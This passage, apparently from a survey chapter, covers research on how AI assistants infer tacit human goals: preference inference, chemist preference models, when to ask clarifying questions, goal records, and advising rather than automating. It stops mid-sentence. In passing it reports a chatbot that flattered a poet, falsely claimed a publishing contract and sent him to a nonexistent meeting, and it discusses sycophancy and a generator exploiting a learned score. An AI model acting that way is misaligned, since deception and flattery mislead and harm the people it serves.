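In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of incomplete goals, one remedy was to hold constant everything the stated goal leaves out, but someone had to know what those things were. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) proposes inferring them from the robot's surroundings. People have usually been acting in a room before the robot arrives, so the state of the room already reflects some of what they want. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room, for example, suggests that people have taken care to walk around it.

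Their algorithm considers the histories that could have led to the present state s₀ and adds up their probabilities under each reward function:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), over all histories that end in s₀

Here θ stands for the weights in the reward function. The algorithm searches for the weights that make the present state most probable, after allowing for a prior. The robot then acts on a combination of these inferred preferences and its explicit instructions.

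Shah and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds with a simulated person, Alice. In most tests, the robot was told to reach a purple door but wasn't told about something else Alice cared about. In the toy train test, it was supposed to avoid stepping on a moving train, and in the battery test it was supposed to keep the train running by replacing its battery. In the apple test, the robot had no instructions, and its only clue was two apples in a basket. Shah and colleagues compared their algorithm with a robot that only followed the instructions, one that avoided changing the features of the starting state, and one that avoided making other states harder to reach.

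| Test | Instructions alone | Avoids changes | Keeps states reachable | Infers from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Picking apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Replacing the train's battery | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

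The robot that avoids changes breaks the train at once, because a broken train stays in one place. The algorithm also fails when the robot knows that Alice started far from the vase. She would never have come near it, so the robot learns nothing from finding it intact and walks into it. When the robot does not know where she started, it considers histories in which she might have broken the vase, and so avoids the vase.

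The evidence is better for inferring what to leave alone than what to do. If the robot overestimates how long Alice has been there, it will treat the intact vase as even stronger evidence that she cares about the vase. But two apples picked over such a long period will suggest that she has little interest in apples. Similarly, a free afternoon in a traveller's half-finished plan is more likely to be deliberate if they have worked on the plan for a week than if they started it five minutes ago.

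The algorithm also needs a model of how the world works and a list of features that might matter. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the hand-written features and the exhaustive search through histories with learned models. Their algorithm could reproduce a particular skill in a physics simulator from a single state of an ideal performance. Both studies used simulations, so neither shows how well the method would work with the untidier traces that real people leave.

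### When the goal drifts

An assistant that treats the goal as constant is slow to detect a change in it. Suppose a traveller chooses the museum ten times and then becomes thrifty. Under the two-traveller model above, the assistant needs to see seven park visits before it rates thrift as more likely than a love of museums.

The assistant could allow for the traveller's goal to change. If it assumes a one in ten chance that the goal has switched before each choice, two visits to the park are enough to reduce the probability that the traveller loves museums to 0.14. But under this assumption the assistant can never become very sure of the goal. Even if the traveller always chose museums, the probability would not rise above about 0.95.

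However, a change in behaviour does not always mean a change of goal. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes that, according to psychology, people's surroundings and earlier behaviour can influence their preferences. A traveller who turns down a fourth museum may just be tired of museums. An assistant whose reward functions cannot represent this tiredness, like those in the day-trip formula, will mistake the refusal for a change of goal.

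### Learning from chemists

Medicinal chemists, who design molecules that might become drugs, make many judgements they find hard to write down as rules. Software can now generate thousands of candidate molecules, but it needs a score to identify the good ones.

Sundin, Voronov and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design*, try to infer a chemist's tacit limits. The chemist chooses the relevant properties, such as molecular weight, and guesses how much each matters and what range is acceptable. The assistant treats the true upper and lower limits as unknown. It shows the chemist a molecule, receives a yes or no, and updates its probabilities over the limits, assuming that the chance of a yes equals the molecule's score. The software then generates new molecules with the updated score. The method assumes that the chemist's goal stays the same.

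Sundin and colleagues tested this with a simulated chemist and seven properties, with 14 unknown limits in total. After 110 answers, the generated molecules were significantly better than those the software produced without a score. How the assistant picked the molecules to ask about made no significant difference.

In a second task, a chemist rated how likely molecules were to act on the dopamine receptor DRD2, and the assistant learned a score from the ratings without assuming a fixed formula. With simulated, error-free ratings, the best method needed fewer than 70 to bring the average predicted activity of the generated molecules to 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the ratings had large errors, it needed up to 190.

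Only this second task involved a real person, a medicinal chemist who co-wrote the paper. Over three runs of 100 ratings each, average predicted activity rose from 0.18 to 0.52. It rose from 0.33 to 0.85 in the best run and did not improve in another, where the first, randomly chosen molecules were uninformative. This is encouraging but very limited evidence about tacit goals, because whether a molecule acts on a receptor is a fact about the molecule. The experiment shows that an assistant can learn some of what a chemist knows, but the part of the study about what a chemist wants had no human participants.

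Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) studied many more people in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*. Over several months, 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis made more than 5,000 comparisons. Each time, they saw two molecules and chose the one they would rather follow up in an early search for a drug. The question was deliberately vague so that the chemists would answer quickly and use whatever criteria came naturally.

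Choung and colleagues first checked whether chemists shared a judgement that could be learned. In two preliminary rounds, 9 and then 14 chemists judged the same 200 pairs, plus 20 repeats. Agreement between chemists was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second, on a scale (kappa) where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Chemists' agreement with their own earlier choices was about 0.60 in both rounds. This higher self-consistency suggests that some of the disagreement between chemists reflects differences in taste or experience and not just carelessness.

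The model gives each molecule a score and converts the difference between two molecules' scores into the probability that a chemist prefers one to the other. This is the noisy choice rule for two options, with a neural network as the reward function. Choung and colleagues found that its predictive performance, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1, rose from 0.60 with 1,000 comparisons to more than 0.74 with 5,000, and was still rising when the data ran out. The molecules' scores correlated only weakly with standard chemical measures (at most 0.4), so the model had learned something that those measures don't capture.

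The model did not learn any one chemist's goal, though. In the main rounds each pair went to only one chemist, and the model treated all 35 as a single judge. A company may want that from a general filter, but a chemist with unusual priorities would get one that reflects their colleagues' average taste. The earlier *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (Kutchukian et al., 2012) modelled chemists separately and found that one mainly preferred larger molecular fragments, while polarity mattered most to another.

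The study also shows why comparisons are poor at revealing limits. In the first round, chemists complained about "plague vs. cholera" pairs, in which both molecules contained clearly unacceptable parts. They had to choose one anyway, so their choice could not show that they would have rejected both. Before asking any more questions, Choung and colleagues removed such molecules with an existing set of explicit rules. The model therefore learned preferences among molecules that had already passed those rules.

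The score worked less well outside that range, so a learned goal can be incomplete in the same way as a stated one. When Choung and colleagues used the score to steer software that generates molecules, they found it useful to stop before the score reached extreme values. Otherwise the software produced odd or chemically invalid molecules, probably because it was exploiting the score in regions where the model had no comparisons to learn from.

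Choung and colleagues report that Novartis projects now use the score to filter large sets of molecules, but not whether this leads to better drugs. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, a paper by other researchers, uses 1,000 of the comparisons to test whether language models share chemists' preferences. Since the chemists themselves agreed only moderately, even a perfect copy of one chemist would score well below 100% on such a test.

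Later tools collect more specific feedback. With *Metis*, chemists can like or dislike a whole molecule and also mark the parts they consider liabilities. The marks show the assistant where the problem lies, which a rejection alone does not. But one of the tool's two methods treats the marked parts as one of several equally weighted terms in the score, so other attractive features could in principle offset a liability, even if the chemist meant the mark as an absolute limit.

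A pair of molecules may not show everything that guides chemists. *The Chemical Imitation Game* argues that an experienced chemist also considers whether a molecule is affordable to make and new enough to patent, and that training data only partly capture this knowledge. Much of it is private information rather than a tacit goal.

### Similar judgements without communication

An assistant might also have a good guess about a person's outlook before seeing any of their choices. *TUX* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely people and AI systems resemble each other in outlook. In its task, taken from the party game Wavelength, a player places an item on a scale with two opposite ends, for example a beach between "calm" and "crowded", or bungee jumping between "stressful" and "thrilling".

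The participants were 241 people recruited online and 200 AI agents, each a language model with an invented life history and personality. They completed the same personality questionnaires and then placed items without communicating or receiving feedback. The Tacit Understanding Index (TUX) for a person and an agent is 1 minus the average distance between their placements, on scales from 0 to 1. If a person places two items at 0.7 and 0.2 and an agent places them at 0.5 and 0.4, their index is 0.8.

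Li and colleagues expected people to resemble agents with similar personalities. The agent closest to each person in personality scored 0.667 on average, compared with 0.651 for agents in general. The difference is statistically reliable but small, about three points on a 200-point slider. Neither score is high, since two players who placed every item at random would also average 0.667. However, real placements are not spread evenly along the scale, so agents in general are a fairer baseline than random placement.

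Even the small difference should be read with caution, for two reasons. Li and colleagues ran the agents on four language models and chose one for the main analysis partly because it showed the largest gap between matched and other agents. In addition, people had to guess where a "like-minded peer" would place each item, while the agents answered for themselves.

Personality, decision-making style and confidence together explained at most 19% of the variation in the index. Confidence was the strongest predictor. More confident people resembled the agents less, apparently because they placed items closer to the ends of the scale. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a personality profile would be least useful as a prior for the people with the most definite views, so an assistant would need to learn more about them from their choices.

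## Asking about goals, and the assistant's influence on them

The assistant could ask a traveller about their taste instead of inferring it from ten visits to the park. But questions take time and attention, and a person with a tacit goal may not know the answer. The conversation may also change what the person wants.

### When a question is worth asking

The *value of information* of a question is the improvement in a decision that the assistant can expect from hearing the answer first. The idea dates from the 1960s, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to assistants built on language models. Suppose b(θ) is the assistant's probability that the person has goal θ, and U(θ, a) is the value of action a to someone with that goal. An assistant that acts at once can expect

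V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

An answer y to question q would change the assistant's probabilities from b to b_y. The value of the question is the average over the possible answers, minus the value of acting now:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) · V(b_y) − V(b)

The assistant then subtracts c, the burden the question places on the person. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts without asking if no result is above zero.

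The traveller in the earlier example is either a museum lover (museum 2, park 0) or thrifty (museum 0, park 1). The assistant has to book either the museum or the park, and could first ask which the traveller prefers.

| What the traveller has done so far | Chance of a museum lover | Best booking now | Value of booking now | Value after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | Museum | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
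| Chosen a museum once | 0.77 | Museum | 1.54 | 1.77 | 0.23 |
| Chosen a park once | 0.14 | Park | 0.86 | 1.14 | 0.28 |

If asking a question loses 0.25, the assistant should ask after the park visit but not after the museum visit, even though it is more certain about the traveller after the park (86%) than after the museum (77%). An assistant that asked whenever its confidence was below 80% would get both cases wrong, because it would ignore how much each mistake loses. Sending a museum lover to the park loses 2, while sending a thrifty traveller to the museum loses only 1.

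The table assumes the traveller always answers correctly. If one answer in five were wrong, the value of asking at the start would fall from 0.50 to 0.20. If one in three were wrong, it would be zero, because even after the answer "park" the museum would have the same expected value as the park. So people can know their own tastes better than chance, but not well enough to make the question worthwhile.

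The cost c is also hard to set. Dong and colleagues use the same cost for every question, but *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) raises it for questions that are hard to read or unlikely to be useful. A score of 8 out of 10 for expected usefulness adds 0.2 to the cost, and a score of 2 adds 0.8. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. An assistant that searches for a missing detail leaves the person free to help with another task, but each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed.

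### Letting a language model ask

The formula needs a set of possible goals, and a tacit goal may not be in that set. A language model can raise considerations that nobody listed in advance. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes and then predicted their judgements on new cases. Each of the 388 participants was asked about one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

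GPT-4 asked some participants open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and made up examples for others to judge. Another group wrote a short paragraph about their preferences instead. For the articles, two further groups labelled existing examples. Li and colleagues scored each method by the probability that GPT-4 assigned to participants' actual answers.

GPT-4's questions did better than the written paragraph in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph on every subject, although the study was too small to establish this for the moral questions. People generally found answering GPT-4 less demanding than writing the paragraph.

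A written description can mislead. In the email task, GPT-4 predicted slightly worse with people's descriptions than with no information about them. This may have been chance, but some people also described rules they didn't follow. One participant could recognise an acceptable address but could not state the rule. They wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu".

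Li and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4 playing invented people. The imitation worked well for articles and email addresses but not for moral judgements. This matters because much of the later research relies on simulated users.

### Requests with details missing

Dong and colleagues tested their rule on models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with four tasks:

| Task | What the assistant has to find out | Reward |
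|---|---|---|
| Guess an animal | Which of 100 animals is correct | 1 if correct |
| Diagnose a patient | Which of 15 diseases is correct | 10 if correct |
| Recommend one of three flights | How the traveller weighs eight features, after five earlier choices | The flight's value to that traveller |
| Buy a product online | Details that the researchers removed from the request | Up to 1 for a close match |

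The language model estimates the probability of each possible goal, proposes a few questions and predicts the answers. It then re-estimates the probabilities for each predicted answer to calculate the value of each question. Dong and colleagues compared this method with acting at once, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model judge whether it was ready, and asking until its stated confidence passed a threshold.

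The value-of-information rule matched or beat the best of these alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand. On the two guessing tasks together, with a penalty of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14 utility points, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. When the penalty was high, its advantage was at most 1.36 points. Someone still has to decide how a minute of the person's time compares with a wrong diagnosis, although Dong and colleagues describe the method as free of tuning.

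*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar rule to open-ended requests. The model proposes five interpretations of a request and five questions, and asks the best question only if doing so is worth more than answering immediately. A second language model plays the user and responds according to a fixed "true intent".

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to ask for clarification when necessary either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail. They therefore trained models with two rewards. One depended on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer, and the other on whether the model asked about ambiguous requests and answered clear ones.

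Another trained system, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague requests in a test called IN3. It correctly decided whether to ask for 83.95% of all requests, vague and clear. The second measure is necessary because a system that always asked would score 100% on the first. Both scores were the highest among the methods compared.

More questions can also make the result worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies programming tasks with a simulated user, reports that irrelevant or unusable answers can cancel out the benefit of extra questions. In the formula, an answer that takes no effort to get never does harm, because an ideal decision maker can ignore it, but the models evidently do not ignore irrelevant or unusable answers.

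*When Should AI Agents Ask?* cites a finding by Gulati and colleagues that the value of an answer to a clarifying question depends on what information is missing and how far the work has progressed. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that models differ widely in how they seek clarification, and cites a benchmark of 285 tasks with missing details.

An assistant can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes this response from asking and from showing no sign of noticing that anything is missing. Stating an assumption may suit a tacit goal better than asking, because the traveller may find it easier to object to "I assumed you want a quiet afternoon" than to describe the ideal afternoon.

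Most of these experiments have a correct answer or a fixed intention before the first question. They are therefore weak evidence about people who have not yet decided, as are the tests with simulated travellers.

### Writing the goal down

A person's answers about their goals are of little use later if the assistant forgets them or confuses them with its own guesses. Two proposals would keep an explicit record of goals that both the person and the assistant can inspect.

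Jain (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, worries that assistants tend to agree with people and build unspoken assumptions into their advice. Jain proposes recording each *premise*, a claim that justifies an action, and marking it as draft, contested, committed or rejected. The system blocks an important action unless every premise it depends on is committed, or the person overrides the block and the system records the risk. The language model can propose changes, but separate software enforces the rule.

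Jain illustrates the proposal with an invented example of a physics teacher. The teacher sets a target of 80% on practice questions about Newton's third law, and a student scores 85% but cannot explain why the forces are equal and opposite or apply the idea to swimming. The assistant marks the premise "drill score implies transfer" as contested. Before the student moves on, it proposes a short test in which the student explains the law and solves a slightly different problem.

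The response to a conflict depends on the kind of premise involved. If a goal or constraint is in doubt, the person reconsiders it. If a belief about cause and effect is in doubt, the assistant looks for a way to test it. If the dispute is about what counts as good enough evidence, as it is here, the two negotiate the standard. These distinctions keep a missing goal from being confused with a missing fact. The assistant should challenge a premise only when the answer could change the action and is worth the interruption.

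The weakness is that the rule can block an action only because of a premise that someone has recorded, so it protects a tacit goal only after something has revealed it. In the example, the teacher's real goal became clear because the student struggled in class. If nobody had noticed, the record would have shown that the target was met.

*Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lasting record of a worker's goals, called a *goal layer*. Each entry answers seven questions: what, who, who else, when, where, why and how. "Why" links a goal to the broader ones it serves, and "how" links it to smaller steps. An assistant asked to summarise a report could then use this record to check whether the summary was for a meeting or a new project.

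The record also shows which goals the person stated and which the system inferred. An inferred goal remains a suggestion until the person accepts it. Molinaro and colleagues cite evidence for involving both the person and the assistant. Bond and colleagues found in 2008 that people often left out objectives they later recognised as important, which is a reason for an assistant to suggest some. But Chi and colleagues found in 2026 that people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-generated ones, even when the AI's were equally relevant and better worded.

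Molinaro and colleagues admit that such a record would be hard to check. Documents and messages show what a worker has done, not what they want to happen next, and even the worker's own account of their goals may be incomplete. Constantly asking workers to confirm changes would burden them, and employers could use the record to monitor them.

No experiment has tested either proposal as a whole. Evidence supports some of the parts, including the findings on omitted objectives and self-set goals, and the simulations of when to ask. Jain predicts that people will reach equally good decisions faster, wrongly accept or override advice less often, and reopen fewer settled questions in later sessions, but these predictions remain untested.

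### Who added which requirement

The value-of-information formula treats θ as fixed, so it assumes that an answer can reveal the goal without changing it. In 2023, Li and colleagues checked this assumption by comparing people questioned by GPT-4 with people who had written a description. About the same share of each group said yes to each test case. This is reassuring about short interviews, but individual changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Also, GPT-4 only asked questions and made up examples, whereas an assistant that drafts a plan makes many small decisions for the person.

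*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* traces these decisions through a conversation. It breaks each goal down into an outcome, such as a one-day itinerary for New York, and requirements that someone could check with a yes or no, such as a rest stop after lunch. The tracing works as follows:

1. A language model splits each message into separate actions and labels them as shaping the goal, carrying it out or neither.
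2. It lists the requirements and notes who created, revised or deleted each one.
3. It looks back for earlier actions that led to a requirement, either directly or by providing context, and scores their influence from 1 to 5.
4. It adds up the scores for the person and the assistant.

The method was over 90% accurate in manual checks. The researchers applied it to 638 public conversations with commercial chatbots, of which 293 were about writing, 177 about programming, 92 about data analysis and 76 about planning.

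People did 75 to 89% of the shaping, and the chatbots did 96 to 99% of the carrying out. But the chatbots contributed more to the details, creating 33% of the requirements in writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. In a separate set of conversations with agents, which can act without first sending a message, the agents created only 5%, 18% and 6%.

The chatbot's influence was often indirect. In a sample of 30 requirements that users had added themselves, 60% were prompted by a draft or other material from the chatbot. This influence may well be welcome, since drafts help people discover what they want.

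The researchers then tried to change how much the assistant shaped the goal. They used simulated users, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro taking turns in each role:

| Instructions to the simulated user | Requirements created by the assistant |
|---|---|
| No special instructions | 30.65% |
| May ask for recommendations or invite next steps | 51.47% |
| May be vague about what it wants | 69.64% |

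In another 288 runs, the assistant created 42.9% of the requirements when it had to send a message before using a tool, and 24.5% when it could act silently. Making an assistant announce its plans keeps the person informed but also gives it more chances to suggest what the plans should include.

If real people behave like these simulated users, the assistant will have the most influence over people who cannot say what they want. The correlation between the number of requirements and the quality of the output was almost exactly zero. Results met the assistant's requirements more often than the user's (75.1% against 62.7%), mainly because the assistant often fulfilled a requirement in the turn it introduced it.

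Ten people also planned trips with a language model and rated each side's contribution before and after seeing the analysis. The largest change was in ratings of people's own share of the work, which fell by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Ratings of who had shaped the goal moved in both directions, so although ratings of the model's part typically changed by 1.6 points, their average fell by only 0.4. Participants therefore revised their views considerably, but did not consistently find that the model had shaped their goals more than they had thought. All ten used AI frequently, and the scores they saw on the screen may have influenced their new ratings.

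The method counts only goals that someone stated. If the assistant adds a rest stop and the traveller keeps it, the record is the same whether the traveller had always wanted one, started to want one when they saw it, or didn't care enough to object.

### Finding words for one's values

In advance care planning, people record which medical treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people aged 40 or over to train a GPT-4o-based assistant to make such decisions for them. Participants first described the activities they valued, their goals for care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. In each, they decided whether they would want resuscitation before seeing the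 assistant's recommendation and reasons.

Several participants used the assistant to work out what they thought. One said that "the bot give me words that describe what I'm feeling", and another felt that the assistant was training them rather than the other way round. A third wanted it to ask, "What if you were suffering in that condition?" Nine of the 15 participants revised their stated preferences between scenarios. After a scenario about moving to a nursing home, one lowered both the pain and the cost they would accept from 5 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

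Sim and colleagues report that participants agreed with the assistant in 65 of 75 decisions, or 86.7%. This overstates how well the assistant predicted what they wanted, because participants' first choices matched its recommendation in only 56 cases, or 75%. In nine of the other 19, the person first chose the opposite but then said the recommendation reflected what they wanted.

Sim and colleagues suggest that in these nine cases the assistant's reasons helped people see their own values more clearly. People may also have deferred to a confident explanation, which is a risk with any advice. One participant complained that the assistant was too agreeable and wanted it to be more critical. The study recorded agreement only during the workshop, so its data cannot separate these explanations. Asking again a week later would have helped, because preferences formed during a decision sometimes fade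 within days.

### When help becomes replacement

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that an assistant can leave every choice formally with a person while weakening their ability to make it. Ji borrows three terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. *Opting* means knowingly facing a life-changing and often irreversible decision, aware of the life one is giving up. *Converting* means being pushed into a new outlook, and *drifting* means taking small steps without noticing where they lead. Ji argues that AI can make converting or drifting feel like opting.

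People facing a major decision often don't yet know what they value, and what they go on to experience may change their values. They learn what they value slowly, by trying things, being disappointed and talking to others. An assistant that quickly turns a vague hope into a ranked plan may cut this process short, so that the plan feels like the person's own before they understand its drawbacks or the alternatives. Offering more options doesn't solve the problem if the assistant has also decided what counts as success.

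Ji opens with a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry. Over several months, a chatbot praised his poems, claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract worth 100,000 yuan and sent him to a meeting that did not exist. This case doesn't isolate Ji's point, because an honest chatbot would have avoided most of the harm. A better example is Ji's student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make it valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs that the degree leads to.

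Ji concedes that nobody forms goals without outside influence, and the best reply starts there. Teachers, families, markets and stories all shape what people want. Without an assistant, a person may have to rely on whatever comes to mind, and Bond and colleagues' finding suggests that this leaves out things they care about. In the care planning study, one participant had given up on the official website because it had so many questions and no guidance. Another recalled that he panicked in his mother's last hours and told the doctor the opposite of what she wanted. Help with forming and recording a goal could strengthen these people's judgement. Ji also offers no way to measure the ability that AI is supposed to weaken, so it is hard to tell when the argument would count against a particular assistant.

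Ji answers that the kind of influence matters. A teacher's advice is usually one of several sources of guidance, and the student has time to test it. An assistant can combine many influences into one fast and confident recommendation. People with money and good advisers can treat that recommendation as one opinion among others, but for someone with little other guidance it may be the only one, and a mistake does more harm. Ji seems right about who is most at risk, although this is more a reason not to rely on a single adviser than an objection to AI advisers in particular.

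So an assistant that first suggested a goal may have helped the person or replaced their judgement. Who suggested the goal matters less than whether the person saw serious alternatives, can explain the goal in their own words, and still holds it later, when the assistant isn't there. These checks seem worth the trouble for a decision about resuscitation, but they would be excessive for a day trip, where a traveller who dislikes the suggested museum can leave.

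Ji also wants assistants to state the values they assume, keep alternatives visible before an irreversible step, and record their assumptions so that people can revisit the decision. The goal layer's labels for stated and inferred goals would help with this. Asking for the person's choice before showing a recommendation, as Sim and colleagues did, is also a useful precaution. If they had shown the recommendation first, the nine reversals would have looked like ordinary agreement.

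## Planning advice when the person makes every choice

An assistant that can only give advice has no effect unless the traveller acts on its recommendations, so it has to predict how the traveller will respond. De Peuter and Kaski treat giving advice as a decision problem for the assistant and call the approach *AI-advised decision making*. It uses the same cycle of recommendation, response and updated beliefs as the AI-assisted design framework described earlier.

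### From recommendation to action

The assistant's problem has the same states and rewards as the traveller's, but its actions are recommendations. A recommendation a′ leads to a new state only through the action a that the person then takes:

T_ωθ(s′ | s, a′) = Σ π̂(a | s, a′; θ, ω) · T(s′ | s, a)

The sum runs over all the actions available to the person. T is the ordinary transition rule, ω stands for the person's tastes as before, and θ here stands for their biases. The user model π̂ gives the probability of each action after each recommendation. Suppose the assistant recommends the Louvre, and the user model gives a 70% chance that the traveller adds it and a 30% chance that they add a market instead. The assistant then plans for both possible trips, weighting them by these probabilities.

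In De Peuter and Kaski's user model, the person starts by picking the best action they can find on their own, following the noisy choice rule. They then compare it with the recommendation and switch with probability

P(switch) = exp(β₂Δ) / (1 + exp(β₂Δ))

Δ is the gain the person expects from switching to the advice. With β₂ = 2, they switch 88% of the time when Δ is 1, half the time when it is 0, and 12% of the time when it is −1. β₂ can be higher than β₁, which governs the person's own search, because comparing two options is easier than finding the best of a hundred. In the day-trip simulation, β₂ is ten times β₁. A person who is designing something can also decide to change nothing, and the model treats this as the same kind of comparison.

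The person's biases come from their understanding of the problem, which may be too narrow. A traveller who won't consider sights more than 500 metres from the current route will reject a distant museum however much they would enjoy it. An assistant that has noticed this habit can recommend a sight nearer the route.

The best recommendation can differ from the choice the assistant would make alone. One example is the earlier traveller, who is equally likely to be a museum lover (museum 2, park 0) or thrifty (museum 0, park 1), with β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 2.

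| Recommendation | Museum lover visits the museum | Thrifty traveller visits the park | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 73% | 1.25 |
| Museum | 99.8% | 64% | 1.32 |
| Park | 86% | 97% | 1.35 |

An assistant that had to book for the traveller would book the museum, with an expected value of 1.00. As an adviser it does better with either recommendation, because the traveller still uses their own knowledge to decide, and it does best by recommending the park. Wrongly recommending the park does little harm, because a museum lover who has already picked the museum would switch only 2% of the time, whereas a thrifty traveller who has picked the park would switch 12% of the time if the assistant recommended the museum.

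### Recommending something in order to learn

A person's response to a recommendation also reveals something about them, and sometimes this information is worth more than the immediate improvement. Suppose half of all travellers love ships, the other half love art, and the assistant has two recommendations left. The first can be a famous tower or a small ship exhibition. The tower is worth 2 to everyone. The exhibition is worth 1 to ship lovers, and art lovers refuse it. The second recommendation can be a large ship museum or a large art museum, each worth 10 to the travellers who love its subject and nothing to the others.

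If the assistant recommends the tower first, it gains 2 but then has to guess which museum to recommend, so its expected total is 2 + 5 = 7. If it recommends the exhibition first, it gains only 0.5 on average, but it learns from the traveller's response which museum to recommend, so its expected total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. An assistant that considered only the next step would recommend the tower, learn nothing from the traveller's acceptance, and pick the wrong museum half the time.

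Calculating this exactly is impossible in the day trip, with its 100 sights and its enormous number of possible tastes. De Peuter and Kaski use a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which estimates the value of each recommendation by simulating many possible futures. It works as follows:

1. The planner draws one possible traveller, with particular tastes and biases, from the assistant's posterior.
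2. It simulates a sequence of recommendations and uses the user model to generate that traveller's responses.
3. It adds up the rewards according to that traveller's tastes and updates the average value of each recommendation along the way.
4. It repeats this with newly drawn travellers and finally makes the recommendation with the highest average.

Within a simulation, the planner picks the recommendation with the highest value of

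average value + c · √(ln N / n)

N is the number of times it has reached this point, n is the number of times it has tried this recommendation there, and c sets how much it explores. The second term favours rarely tried recommendations.

The planner doesn't have to update the posterior separately for every imagined response. In the example above, only ship lovers accept the exhibition, so every simulated traveller who reaches the branch after an acceptance is a ship lover. The average values on that branch are therefore the values for ship lovers, and the planner correctly chooses the ship museum next. The value of the first recommendation thus includes the value of what the planner learns from the response.

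This takes a lot of computing. For the day trip, the planner ran 750,000 simulations per recommendation and looked only two recommendations ahead. Simulated trips averaged about ten hours of processor time each, which would be far too slow for a real traveller without a faster method or more hardware.

### The day-trip simulation

De Peuter and Kaski ran the day-trip experiment 75 times, each time with a new simulated traveller and a new set of sights. Besides pure advice, they tested a version that could also change the trip directly. They compared both with an unassisted traveller and three kinds of automation:

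- *Learn, then automate* watches the traveller plan alone for a while, infers their tastes and biases, and then plans a new trip without them.
- *Compare, then automate* asks the traveller to choose between pairs of trips, picking the pairs it expects to learn most from, and then plans alone.
- *Partial automation* plans by default but can return control to the traveller for a step when it is unsure, and learns from what they do.

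The measure was the value of the trip after a given number of interactions, each a choice the traveller made or a question they answered. The assistant's own changes did not count as interactions, since they take the traveller no effort.

Advice alone produced significantly better trips than every alternative from 18 interactions onwards. It started slowly because the trip was initially empty and only the traveller could add sights. Advice with direct changes beat all the alternatives from 8 interactions onwards.

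De Peuter and Kaski attribute the advising assistant's lead more to what happens after a mistake than to better knowledge of the traveller's tastes. A traveller usually ignores a bad recommendation, whereas a bad direct change alters the trip. The advising assistant did infer the traveller's tastes somewhat more accurately, but in their view the differences are too small to explain its lead. The hybrid could also use its estimate of its own uncertainty to decide whether to make a change or only suggest one.

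To find out whether inferring the 500-metre habit helped, De Peuter and Kaski tested one assistant that assumed nobody had it and another that assumed everybody did. The full version, which inferred whether each traveller had the habit, did significantly better than both after 11 interactions. Before that, the habit made little difference because there were still good sights nearby. The full version identified whether a traveller had the habit with 95% accuracy after only two interactions, although it only had to choose between two possibilities the researchers had defined in advance.

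In a further 50 runs, no traveller had the habit of refusing to consider distant sights, and the assistant knew this. Advice then beat all the alternatives from 9 interactions onwards, and the power to make direct changes brought no significant benefit. Much of the hybrid's advantage in the main experiment therefore probably came from adding distant sights that travellers refused to consider. The simulation counts these additions as a gain because it defines the refusal as a bias. If a real traveller refused distant sights because they disliked walking, adding them would violate a tacit constraint. An assistant that only gave advice would leave the traveller free to enforce that constraint.

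The share of recommendations that travellers accepted rose over the first five interactions, as the assistant's estimates improved, but fell sharply after ten. It fell because travellers had already added most of the sights they liked, not because the estimates had become worse. Travellers also became less willing to accept randomly chosen recommendations. A designer who judged an adviser by its acceptance rate could therefore conclude that it was failing when the trip was just nearly finished.

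### The inventory simulation

In the other experiment, a manager decides how much of three products to make in each of 50 periods, with a limit of 12 items per period. Making too few loses customers, while unsold stock costs money to store. The manager can't undo production the way a traveler can remove a museum from a draft itinerary, so mistakes have lasting effects.

The assistant knows the demand forecasts but not the profit on each product, the storage cost or the cost of losing customers. The simulated manager plans with a single number for demand, the average plus θ standard deviations. If demand averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, an optimist with θ = 1 plans for 3 and a pessimist with θ = −1 plans for 1. The assistant has to infer θ along with the costs and profits. Over 20 runs, the average total rewards were:

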